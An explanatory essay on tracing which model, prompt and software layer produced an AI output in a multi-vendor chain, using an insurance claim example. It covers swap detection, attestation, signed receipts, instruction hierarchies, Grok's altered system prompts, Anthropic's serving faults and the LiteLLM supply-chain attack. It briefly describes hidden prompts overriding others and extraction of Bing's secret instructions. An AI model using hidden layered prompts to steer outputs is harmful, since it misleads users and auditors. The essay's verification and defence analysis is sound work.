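Suppose the platform vendor reports that the summaries come from the cloud company's insurance fine-tune. The insurer still has nothing to compare them with, because the cloud company doesn't publish the fine-tune's weights. For a closed model like GPT-5, a tester can use the developer's own API as the trusted source, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did. But only the cloud company sells this fine-tune, so the insurer has no separate source to test against. Comparing it with the base model wouldn't help, because fine-tuning is expected to change the output.

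The insurer can't send the model its own prompt either, because an uploaded file reaches the model only with the policy clauses and both vendors' system prompts attached. If hidden prompts are as easy to detect as Zhu, Ye and colleagues found, the summaries would fail a comparison with those from a bare copy of the model even if every company were honest. Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, found the same problem with a newer test, which an endpoint serving the right model could fail because of a configuration change. The insurer would need both vendors' prompts to make a fair comparison.

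The insurer also sees the text only after the summary vendor's filter has edited it. Filtering can't add evidence about which model wrote the text, and it usually removes some. If it halved the measurable difference (an invented figure), the insurer would need four times as many answers. If the swap also affected only 10% of answers, the insurer would need 400 times as many, or 100,000 summaries where a direct customer would need 250 to detect a complete swap. At 200 uploads a day, collecting them would take 500 days, and the configuration would have changed many times by then.

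The insurer could run one version of the test itself. Gao and colleagues note that an endpoint's own earlier answers can replace the trusted copy. The insurer could have uploaded 25 old files ten times each in February, kept the summaries, and repeated the process in March. This would have had a fair chance of revealing the new fine-tune, but it could not have distinguished the fine-tune from a reworded system prompt or a new set of policy clauses. Since something in the chain probably changes every month, the test might flag a change nearly every month, usually an unimportant one.

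The summary vendor is better placed to run the test because it can send raw prompts to the endpoint and read the raw answers, but it has no copy of the fine-tune. Only the cloud company has a copy, and it would be testing its own service.

### Evidence that the provider has to supply

If the provider cooperates, its model can carry a hidden mark, so the customer doesn't have to infer the model from its behaviour. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the mark in the reasoning summary, the short explanation that many services now show beside an answer. An outside auditor draws up a secret list of words for each registered model, covering about 30% of its vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those words in its summaries. To check a summary later, the auditor needs only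 the right list, and counts how many of the summary's words are on it.

With false alarms held to 1%, this caught an average of 97.5% to 100% of swaps, depending on the subject. The trials used models with at most 7 billion parameters. Shuffling sentences or deleting words hardly affected the result, but translating the summary into another language and back cut the average to 79% and the worst case to 57.4%. A vendor that paraphrases what it receives could therefore erase much of the mark. The mark also can't confirm which model wrote the answer, because a provider could use the model it advertises for the explanation and a cheaper one for the answer.

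Secure hardware offers stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't secretly read or change. When the provider loads the serving program and the weights, the system computes checksums of both. The hardware then uses a key from the chip's manufacturer to sign a report containing the checksums, called an attestation. The customer checks the signature and compares the checksums with published ones. A compressed copy of the model has a different checksum from the original, so attestation can detect swaps that the statistical tests miss.

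Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, the test closest to commercial use, output fell by about 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. With one request at a time, it fell by 15%. The wait for the first word grew by 9% to 16%. Larger models spread over many chips may behave differently, but these figures suggest that speed is not the main obstacle. The provider has to agree to take part, outsiders have to be able to inspect the serving software, somebody has to publish the right checksums, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

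Even an unexplained checksum would be useful to the insurer. If the cloud company's attestations reached the insurer, it would see one code in February and a different one in March, and would know that the weights or the software had changed.

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a short code that commits it to a set of weights. With each answer, it then supplies a proof that running those weights on a given input produces that output, and the customer can check the proof without seeing the weights. A dispute over a single claim requires this kind of evidence about a specific answer. Generating the proofs has taken too much computation to be practical. Gao and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which proving one prediction by a small image model took 41 minutes. That figure is old, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still described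 the overhead for large language models as substantial.

### The prompts above the attested model

An attestation covers the program and weights inside the sealed environment, but not the input, which includes the medical file, the policy clauses and both system prompts. The cloud company's attestation would therefore be the same whether the summary vendor had told the model to quote doctors word for word or to label every old complaint a condition. A proof of inference does tie the answer to the exact input, but the insurer knows only the file it uploaded, so it can't tell what else the input contained.

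Closing this gap requires separate evidence of the vendors' changes. In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes signed receipts sent with the answer. The API returns a signed statement that ties a checksum of the request to a checksum of the response. Any company that changes the request or the answer along the way signs a receipt linking the version it received to the version it sent on. For the knee claim, one receipt would link the adjuster's upload to the platform's package, a second would link that package to the text that reached the cloud company, and a third would cover the filter.

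Receipts alone would not identify the weights, so the insurer would also need an attestation. Guan also states that receipts can't rule out hidden prompts that they don't record, or show that a recorded change was reasonable. A company can also sign a false statement. The design is a prototype that Guan tested on a simulated chain.

The receipts contain checksums and no text, so the insurer would learn that the summary vendor had changed the request but not what it had added. If the vendor later had to hand over its March prompt in a dispute, anyone with the full request could use the receipts to check that this was the prompt the vendor had sent. But each receipt names the company that signed it, so the summary vendor would have to reveal its supplier to the platform vendor.

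## Grok's changed instructions: the same model, different output

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), and people on the social network X can tag it in a post to get a public reply. Twice in 2025 those replies changed overnight. Both times xAI blamed changes to the instructions added to each request, which a checksum of the model's weights would not detect.

### What xAI said about May and July

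In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide", the widely disputed claim that white South African farmers face genocide, in replies to people who had asked about something else. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that one user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary got a reply about the claim and an anti-apartheid song. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

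xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then posted a statement late on 15 May, which VentureBeat printed in full. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the X bot's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. That person had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten the review and have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock. It did not say who had made the change or what the added words were.

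xAI said the July change was an accident. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, the company updated code upstream of the bot, which added an old set of instructions to the prompt for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) describes how Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic replies, sometimes without provocation. After switching off the bot's replies, xAI's engineers experimented with the prompt and blamed three lines. One described Grok as not afraid "to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

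The last two instructions would look harmless in almost any company's prompt, and a reviewer would probably have approved them. But some of the posts Grok was answering were hateful, so matching their tone made its replies hateful too.

xAI said the change was "independent of the underlying language model". That may well be true of the change, but it is less clearly true of the posts. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models like Grok's learn from unfiltered online text and that the changes seemed to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. Compared with Grok on the morning of 7 July, the cause was the prompt. Compared with another company's model given the same three lines, the cause might turn out to be Grok's training.

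### What outsiders could check

By July, xAI had been publishing its prompts for nearly two months, so outsiders could read them. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* reports that on the evening of Sunday 6 July, the company added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". When the antisemitic posts appeared two days later, this line was the obvious possible cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, linked the two, and xAI deleted the line the same day the posts appeared.

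Outsiders had blamed a line in Grok's published prompt, but xAI then blamed different instructions. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that one of these, the line about offending people, did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. Outsiders may still have been partly right, since the public line could have made the effect of the hidden ones worse. The timing slightly favours xAI's account, because the public line had been live for about 31 hours when the code update went in. But xAI deleted the public line on the same day it switched off the bot, so outsiders could not separate the two effects.

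Outsiders could not confirm that the weights had stayed the same. Musk had announced a much improved Grok on 4 July, and the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, had to ask the company how it had tested that release and what checks it had added after May. The best evidence that the model was not at fault is that xAI left Grok's private chat running while it froze the X account, as KION reported, and said that no other service using its models was affected. If the weights had caused the trouble, the private chats should have shown it too. This assumes both ran on the same weights, which only xAI could check.

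The New York Times later came closer to an independent test by sending the prompts xAI had used on various dates to Grok through the API and asking 41 political questions with each. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the results. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 6 July prompt, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July the prompts had moved more than half the answers to the right, though Grok still leaned left on social questions such as abortion. A version for businesses, without xAI's editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

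The reporters' replay is good evidence that changing the prompt alone can change a model's answer to the same question. It doesn't reconstruct what happened on X on 8 July, because the reporters could replay only the prompts they had, and the API may not have run exactly the same model as the X bot.

### Who writes the instructions, and which ones win

With Grok, one company made the model, wrote the prompt and owned the platform. In most chains several companies add instructions, and those instructions can conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out an order of priority for OpenAI's models. Root rules come first and nobody can override them. Next come system messages, which only OpenAI can supply, then instructions from the developer (the customer building a product on the API), then those from the user. Documents and search results have no authority unless a higher instruction gives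 them some. Applied to the insurer's chain, the scheme would look like this:

| Instruction | Level | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules set by the model developer | Root | Anyone, as far as the developer publishes them |
| Messages the model developer adds to a request | System | The model developer |
| The summary vendor's prompt | Developer | The summary vendor and the company running the model |
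| The platform vendor's prompt | Developer | The platform vendor and every company upstream that handles the request |
| Settings the insurer chooses, if the platform offers any | Developer or user, depending on where the platform puts them | The insurer and the same companies upstream |
| Anything the adjuster types | User | The insurer and the same companies upstream |

Each company can read what reaches it from downstream but not what the companies above it add afterwards, so the insurer can't see most of the highest-ranking instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that developers may not know its system messages exist, and that users may not know about the developer's messages.

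The two vendors' instructions have equal authority. When they conflict, OpenAI's rule is to follow the later one, so the outcome depends on who assembles the final request. Here that is the summary vendor, which could override the platform vendor's prompt by placing its own after it. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will lose business. That reasoning doesn't apply to the postal worker, who never chose the vendor and isn't its customer.

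Models also follow the official order less reliably than the table suggests. *Control Illusion* (2025) found that models behaved inconsistently even on simple conflicts, such as one instruction to answer in English and another to answer in French. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models and found that some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others the position made no difference.

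Adding more levels makes it harder for models to handle conflicting instructions. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 853 tasks containing conflicting instructions on up to 12 levels, with each instruction's rank labelled. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of them. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels. In a separate comparison on coding tasks, models scored 7 to 24 percentage points lower with 12 levels and conflicts than with 6 levels and no conflicts.

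These scores look worse than they are, because a model failed a task if it missed a single winning instruction. GPT-5.4 passed 60.9% of the coding tasks when it reasoned at length, and those tasks had six winning instructions on average. If it followed each with the same probability *p*, independently of the rest, then

p⁶ = 0.609, so p ≈ 0.92.

Getting 92% of instructions right is respectable, and newer models may do better. But these models had labels showing which instruction ranked higher. Nobody has ranked the insurer's two vendors against each other, and it's possible that neither vendor knows there is a conflict.

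### What "Position is Power" measured

The same fact can have a different effect depending on which layer it is in, even when the layers don't conflict. Neumann and colleagues told a model which group the user belonged to, either in the system prompt ("You are talking to...") or at the start of the user's message ("I am..."). The model then described each group in 200 words, and a separate classifier scored how negative the text was.

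The table shows how much the gap between the most and least negative descriptions of a group widened, on average, when the identity was in the system prompt instead of the user's message.

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |

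The difference was always bigger in the larger model. When the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists often "lack the courage and conviction" to stand up for the nation. When the prompt identified the user as a socialist, the model described centrists as people who maintain economic inequality. When the identity was in the user's message instead, the model gave both audiences much the same neutral description.

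The comparison is flawed, though, because the system prompt also included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's version did not. The table therefore measures the combined effect of the position and the extra instruction, which may account for much of the difference. This is hardly more reassuring for a deployer, since vendors routinely add such instructions.

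The same flaw affects the ranking experiment, in which the models put four cases in order of priority. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings have a τ of 1. In the organ-transplant example, only B and C swapped places, so five of the six pairs kept their order and τ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67. In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, stating an identity in the system prompt changed the ranking more than stating it in the user's message, compared with a ranking made without any identity. When the prompts only hinted at the identity through habits and tastes, the user's message changed the order more in the larger models. It therefore seems safer to conclude that the layer matters than that system prompts always have the stronger effect.

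### One added sentence in the claims chain

Suppose instead that the cloud company keeps the same fine-tune. A hospital that also uses the summary vendor complains that summaries leave out old illnesses, so the vendor adds a sentence to its prompt: "List any earlier complaint about the same body part as a pre-existing condition." The postal worker's summary changes from "knee pain in 2019, resolved" to "pre-existing knee condition", and the insurer refuses her claim. The endpoint, the fine-tune's version number and the checksum of the weights stay the same.

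Some invented figures show how hard this would be to notice. Say the insurer handles 1,000 accident claims a month and refuses 10% of them. Another 80 files mention an old complaint that healed. If the new sentence gets 60% of those flagged, and adjusters apply the exclusion to half of the flagged files, the insurer refuses 24 more people a month:

80 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 24.

The refusal rate rises from 10% to 12.4%. But the difference between two such months has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a manager looking at the totals could easily attribute the rise to chance. Grok's users noticed both changes within hours because the replies were public and grotesque. A claim summary is private, and "pre-existing knee condition" is the kind of phrase it normally contains.

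### Publishing system prompts

In May 2025 xAI and Anthropic were among the few big AI companies that published their system prompts, according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. Readable prompts have already proved useful. In February, X users had noticed an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI removed the instruction and told users an employee had added it without asking anyone. On 15 July the company changed Grok's prompt again, partly because the new Grok 4, when asked its surname, had searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Because the prompts were published, Willison could link to the exact edit and the New York Times could test old versions.

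xAI published the prompts by hand, and in July they did not match what was running. Willison suggested updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. That would help, but it might have missed the July text, which came from old code that added instructions to the prompt. A reliable copy would have to include the full text as it reached the model. The public files are also templates, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, and xAI's software fills them in, so only a record made at the time could show what text was sent for a given reply.

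An accurate prompt doesn't explain everything a model does. The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok 4 tended to look up Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions, though its official instructions did not tell it to, and that xAI said it was working on a fix to the model itself.

All this happened in about the shortest chain possible. If the model developer published its instructions, the insurer would see only the top layer. The business version of Grok runs without the X bot's editorial instructions, so a company that buys a product built on it would learn little from reading them. It would need its own vendor's prompt, and vendors seldom publish their prompts.

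### Why vendors keep prompts secret

Some prompts contain information that should stay private. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), an OpenAI paper on training models to rank instructions, includes a sample system message that tells the model not to reveal any passwords, API keys or other private information in its prompt. Protecting such information is a good reason to keep passwords out of prompts, but a weaker reason to hide the rest of the text.

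The commercial reason for secrecy is stronger. The summary vendor trains no models, so its prompt and router are a large part of what it sells, and a competitor could quickly copy the prompt. Secrecy also helps security, because someone who knows the exact rules can write around them. A clinic that had read the summary vendor's prompt could word its letters to avoid triggering a flag. But secrecy offers only limited protection. Microsoft told its Bing chatbot to hide its internal name, "Sydney", and users extracted the instructions anyway.

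These are reasons not to put a prompt on a public website, but they are weaker reasons for withholding it from a customer or an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. They hardly apply to a dated notice that the prompt has changed. Such a notice would reveal none of the text, and the insurer would know when to rerun its old files through the system.

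## Finding the faulty layer after something goes wrong

Grok's users noticed both prompt changes within hours. When some of Claude's answers got worse in August 2025, Anthropic took weeks to find the cause, even though it had trained the model and ran the service. In March 2026, an engineer took 27 minutes to trace a frozen laptop to a malicious release of LiteLLM, a free library that lets a program send requests to many companies' models.

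Both incidents could have reached the insurer if the summary vendor had built its router with LiteLLM and sent its long files to Claude. The insurer would have been three contracts away from the company running the model and might never have heard of LiteLLM.

### Three faults under one model name

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three separate faults in the systems that run Claude. The faults were not in the model weights, and the names customers used to request each model stayed the same throughout.

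The earliest was a routing error. Anthropic was preparing some servers for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. From 5 August, a few short requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more there. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages were then likely to go there too.

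On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, so someone who asked a question in English might see Thai in the answer.

The remaining fault came from an attempted repair. A model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token, then picking one at random according to those probabilities. On TPUs, parts of this calculation ran at different numerical precision and could give different results for which token was most likely, so the most likely token sometimes dropped out. Anthropic had worked around this since December 2024. In late August it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely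 wrong results.

| Fault | Models | Share of requests | Began | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests sent to long-text servers | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August | 4 September | 30 |
| Unlikely words given high probability | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published | 25 August | 2 September | 8 |
| Likeliest words dropped | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published | 26 August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9 and 17 |

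Anthropic did not publish the date it diagnosed each fault, so the date of each fix is the closest measure available. The fixes also took time to spread. The routing fix of 4 September reached Google's cloud by 16 September and was still being rolled out to Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, when the postmortem came out. At best, a provider may be able to correct a hosted model for everyone in an afternoon.

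### A poisoned release of LiteLLM

The attackers reached LiteLLM through one of its dependencies, the security scanner Trivy. According to Giskard (2026), a company whose own software uses LiteLLM, they had already compromised Trivy, and when LiteLLM's build system ran it, the scanner sent them the credentials for publishing new releases. LiteLLM listed a shared build environment among the causes. On 24 March the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. Both versions collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to the attackers.

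At 10:58, a plugin inside Cursor downloaded the newer version of LiteLLM onto a laptop at FutureSearch, an AI research company. Nobody had asked for LiteLLM itself, but the plugin needed it. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the malware in it ran whenever Python started and also started Python, so each copy launched another. About 11,000 processes soon froze the machine.

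FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) describes how an engineer forced a restart and began investigating with Claude Code at 11:13. Claude first blamed a Claude Code session stuck in a loop and wrote that the suspicious commands were not malware. By 11:40 it had found the malicious file inside the LiteLLM package. The engineer had Claude download a fresh copy of the package in isolation. That copy contained the same file, and the engineer emailed PyPI at 11:58.

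Published accounts disagree about how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46, with PyPI blocking the releases at 11:25. The releases can't have been blocked at 11:25, because FutureSearch's own engineer downloaded one at 11:58. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 1 hour 19 minutes from upload to the first report and 2 hours 32 minutes in all. Counting from the upload at 10:39, the first report came at 11:58, when the engineer wrote in, and the bad versions were available until 13:11. PyPI's figure is therefore the most credible. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time.

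### Detecting a fault

Incident response usually means detecting a fault, identifying its source, finding everyone affected, containing the damage, notifying people and preventing a recurrence.

Users began complaining about Claude in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only late in the month. Its own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with a change it had made to its traffic.

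The insurer would have had far less evidence. If 1,000 of its summaries that month came from Anthropic's own service, the initial misrouting rate would have affected about eight of them. Rerunning 25 old files ten times each to check for changes would have produced about two misrouted summaries among 250. A worse summary may also leave something out, which nobody would notice without reading the file.

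The LiteLLM attack was discovered because the attackers left a bug in version 1.82.8 that froze the laptop. Version 1.82.7 didn't have the bug, and FutureSearch added that version to the public warning only at 12:30, almost two hours after the upload. Without the bug, both versions might have stayed up much longer. The insurer's screen would have looked normal, since the malware would have run on the summary vendor's machines and, as far as anyone has reported, stole credentials without altering any answers.

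### Identifying the layer

Anthropic's three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so together they looked like random degradation. Its privacy rules also limit when engineers can read customers' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not always examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce a fault.

A Claude Code user can submit a conversation with one command, but the insurer's adjuster can't. If the summary vendor reported a bad summary for him, it might have to send the postal worker's medical file too. It would be safer for the insurer to start by recording the exact time of each bad summary and passing the times up the chain, so that companies upstream could compare them with their own lists of recent changes.

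LiteLLM was easier to identify because it had left traces on the laptop. Cursor's log showed the plugin downloading LiteLLM, the package's own list of contents included the malicious file, and LiteLLM's public code had no version 1.82.8. The summary vendor could have checked for the same kind of evidence on its own machines, but the insurer could only have asked whether anyone had checked.

### Finding everyone affected

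PyPI could count downloads but, like Apache with Log4j, had no list of customers to warn. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depended directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have accepted the bad versions. It did not count packages that depended on LiteLLM indirectly.

Each company then had to search its own systems. The obvious command shows only which version of LiteLLM is installed now, and a machine created for a single build may exist for only a few minutes. LiteLLM therefore published user-contributed scripts that search old build logs. By default, the scripts searched only up to 12:44 UTC, about 27 minutes before PyPI blocked the releases, so a company that ran them unchanged could have wrongly concluded that it was unaffected.

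Claude customers' exposure depended on where they had bought access. The routing error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's cloud, and the other two faults affected neither platform. The insurer would therefore have needed to know both that its summaries came from Claude and which company was hosting the model.

Anthropic published these percentages but gave customers no way to look up a particular request. The insurer's safest option would have been to reread every claim it refused during the period. If it refused 100 claims a month, then at the initial rate fewer than one of those refusals, on average, would have relied on a misrouted summary, and an employee would have had to read all 100 medical files to find it.

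### Containing the damage and telling people

Anthropic contained its faults by correcting the routing and undoing the other changes. The insurer could not have done either, but it could have switched off the summaries and had adjusters read the files. That is expensive, but it works whichever layer is at fault, and the insurer can do it without anyone else's permission.

Removing LiteLLM was not enough, because stolen credentials keep working until somebody replaces them. The insurer could have immediately cancelled any passwords and keys it had given the platform vendor. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that after a second compromise of LiteLLM in October 2026, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins within about four and a half hours of the upload. If each of three companies took two hours to pass on a warning, the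 insurer would hear after six hours, by which time an attacker that fast would already be trying the stolen logins.

A large customer may stop dealing with the supplier. Mercor, a recruiting startup whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the March attack. Meta halted its work with Mercor, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026).

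Firms that had LiteLLM only because other software they used depended on it relied heavily on the makers of that software for information. Apache Airflow (2026), which makes a popular tool for scheduling data jobs, warned users that its Google add-on uses a Google package that can install LiteLLM. Giskard told its open-source users that they might have received a bad version, and its paying customers that they had not, because it had locked the version for them. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) covered users of its product Opik, and CircleCI's *Reminder* warned customers who might have installed LiteLLM in their automated builds.

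Others heard from social media. In a Python forum thread, *liteLLM compromised?*, a user asked for help confirming a post on X after finding only the clean version 1.82.6 on LiteLLM's page. The project's own channel was unreliable that day. LiteLLM's owner account closed the public report as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded it with comments, and FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the account.

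The notice on Anthropic's public status page, quoted by Willison (2025), listed the models and dates and used the phrase "a small percentage". On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 to the list. This served direct customers reasonably well, but the insurer would not have known whose status page to read.

### Preventing a recurrence

LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute. The bad versions got about 780 a minute, which suggests that nearly half of installations took the newest release. PyPI advises developers to lock the exact versions they use and to set a "cooldown", a rule against installing anything published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked the March and October releases.

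The same cooldown would also delay urgent repairs. The Log4j flaw mostly harmed users who updated slowly, whereas the LiteLLM incident mostly harmed those who updated at once. PyPI recommends pairing the cooldown with a scanner for known flaws, because some update tools let security fixes through before the cooldown ends.

No such rule protects customers from faults like Claude's. The summary vendor can ask for a model version that won't change, if its supplier offers one, but all three faults arose in layers that the version name doesn't cover. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the servers customers use.

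LiteLLM's experience shows the limits of such promises. FutureSearch argued that the March attack would have been prevented by Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that ties uploads to a project's approved build process. LiteLLM adopted it afterwards, but the malicious release in October came through LiteLLM's approved process. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces it to a key that LiteLLM accidentally published in May, then removed from view but never cancelled. The attacker used the key to take control of LiteLLM's code repositories. Releases normally needed approval from an account locked to a device in the office, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to ship fixes faster. This let the attacker request the release with one stolen identity and approve it with another.

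LiteLLM's system signed the result, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. LiteLLM's official Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software, had been safe in March, but in October they were infected too and stayed available for nearly an hour longer than the PyPI version.

### A record for each output

A list of installed components would have helped the summary vendor in March 2026, but not with Claude's faults. Finding out what produced a particular summary requires a record made at the time.

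| Item | Who can record it | What it would settle about the postal worker's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | Every company | Which entries in five companies' logs concern her file |
| Time of each step | Every company | Whether the request ran before or after a given change |
| Version of the base model and of the fine-tune | Cloud company | Whether the March fine-tune wrote it |
| Checksum (hash) of each prompt | The vendor that wrote the prompt | Whether either vendor had changed its wording |
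| Retrieved documents and their versions | Platform vendor | Which exclusion clause the model saw |
| Router's choice | Summary vendor | Which model and host received the file |
| Server group, software version and settings | Cloud company | Whether the request went to a faulty server |
| Filter actions | Summary vendor | Whether the filter removed anything important |
| Checksums of the full input and output | Cloud company | Whether a copy produced later is genuine |

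The entry for servers is easy to leave out. Without it, a misrouted Claude request and a healthy one would have had identical records.

The identifier has to be traceable through every company's logs. If each company assigns its own, it must also keep the one it received, or nobody can match the logs. Guan's signed receipts would make those links harder to forge. With a complete record, a company that found a faulty server could pass down a list of affected requests, and the insurer could reread a handful of files instead of 100.

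A record narrows down which layers could have caused the failure but doesn't prove which one did. If the fine-tune and a prompt both changed on the same day, somebody still has to rerun the file with only one of them changed.

### Why a replay may give a different answer

Randomness alone can change the summary even when the system is working correctly, and turning randomness off does not fully solve this. Anthropic's December 2024 bug appeared with randomness off, when the model should always choose the most likely token.

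A fault can also depend on conditions on the server. The bug that dropped likely words appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). It also depended on which operations ran before or after the faulty one, and on whether engineers had debugging tools on. Anthropic found that the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

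Even a fault that is still present can be hard to hit. If a faulty server handles a share *q* of requests, and each replay is routed independently, the chance that *n* replays all miss it is

(1 − q)^n.

When the fault affected 0.8% of requests, as it did at first, an investigator who replayed a request 100 times would have a 45% chance of never seeing the fault, and would need about 373 replays to reduce that chance to 5%. On Bedrock, where the rate was 0.18%, it would take more than 1,600. Requests to Claude were not routed independently of one another, so one investigator's replays might all go to the same healthy server. Once Anthropic had fixed the fault, no number of replays would have reproduced it.

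So the model may still be at fault even if it writes a good summary on replay. Replays are more useful for measuring how often a model produces a particular kind of output. If the February fine-tune wrote "pre-existing knee condition" in 5 of 50 runs and the March one in 40 of 50, the new fine-tune clearly made the phrase more likely, though the February one might still have written it in the postal worker's summary.

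### Storage, privacy and trade secrets

Storage is the weakest objection to keeping such records. The insurer's 200 uploads a day come to about 50,000 a year. At 200 kilobytes of text per file, that is 10 gigabytes a year, which fits on a phone. A cloud company handling 10 million requests of that size a day would need 2 terabytes a day to store the full text, but only 20 gigabytes a day to store the records without it, at 2 kilobytes each.

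Privacy is a serious objection to keeping logs, because every extra copy of a medical file can be stolen. Logs also record data nobody meant to keep. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that its logs could include unencrypted credentials that customers sent with their requests. Administrators and anyone with access to the monitoring system could read them.

Not every company needs to keep the text, though. The insurer already holds the medical file, the platform vendor can keep old versions of its policy clauses, and each vendor can keep its old prompts. In a dispute they could reassemble the March request, and the cloud company could compare the reassembled request's checksum with the one it had stored. The checksums would match only if the text were identical, down to the last space, so the companies would also need to keep the rules for putting the pieces together.

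Checksums would keep the vendors' prompts hidden, as they do in Guan's receipts. Someone could test a guess at a short prompt against its checksum, unless the vendor added a secret random number to the prompt before calculating the checksum. The summary vendor could also hide its supplier's name by showing the insurer only a code in the router entry and revealing the name to an investigator if a claim went to court.

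None of this takes much work compared with rereading every refused claim, let alone the 33,000 hours one federal department spent on Log4j. But the vendors would do the work and the insurer would get most of the benefit, so the insurer probably has to demand the records before it signs the contract.

### Catalogue numbers for software, status notices for models

The day after the March attack, Schaumann (2026) posted a warning, *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, to a public security mailing list with the flaw's catalogue number, PYSEC-2026-2. The entry at OSV (2026), a database of flaws in open-source software, gives the package name and affected versions in machine-readable form. Ordinary flaws in LiteLLM also get numbers, such as CVE-2026-42208, so the system that catalogued Log4Shell already covers the software around AI models.

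Claude's faults had no catalogue numbers. Anthropic called two of them "issue 1" and "issue 2" in its status notice, and later described three in its postmortem. Each vendor passing on a warning would have had to describe the fault in its own words.

The OECD's AI incident monitor catalogues events and harms, and its entry on LiteLLM covers the breach at Mercor. The monitor can help people study what goes wrong with AI, but the insurer cannot determine from a summary of a breach whether a particular model version is safe to use.

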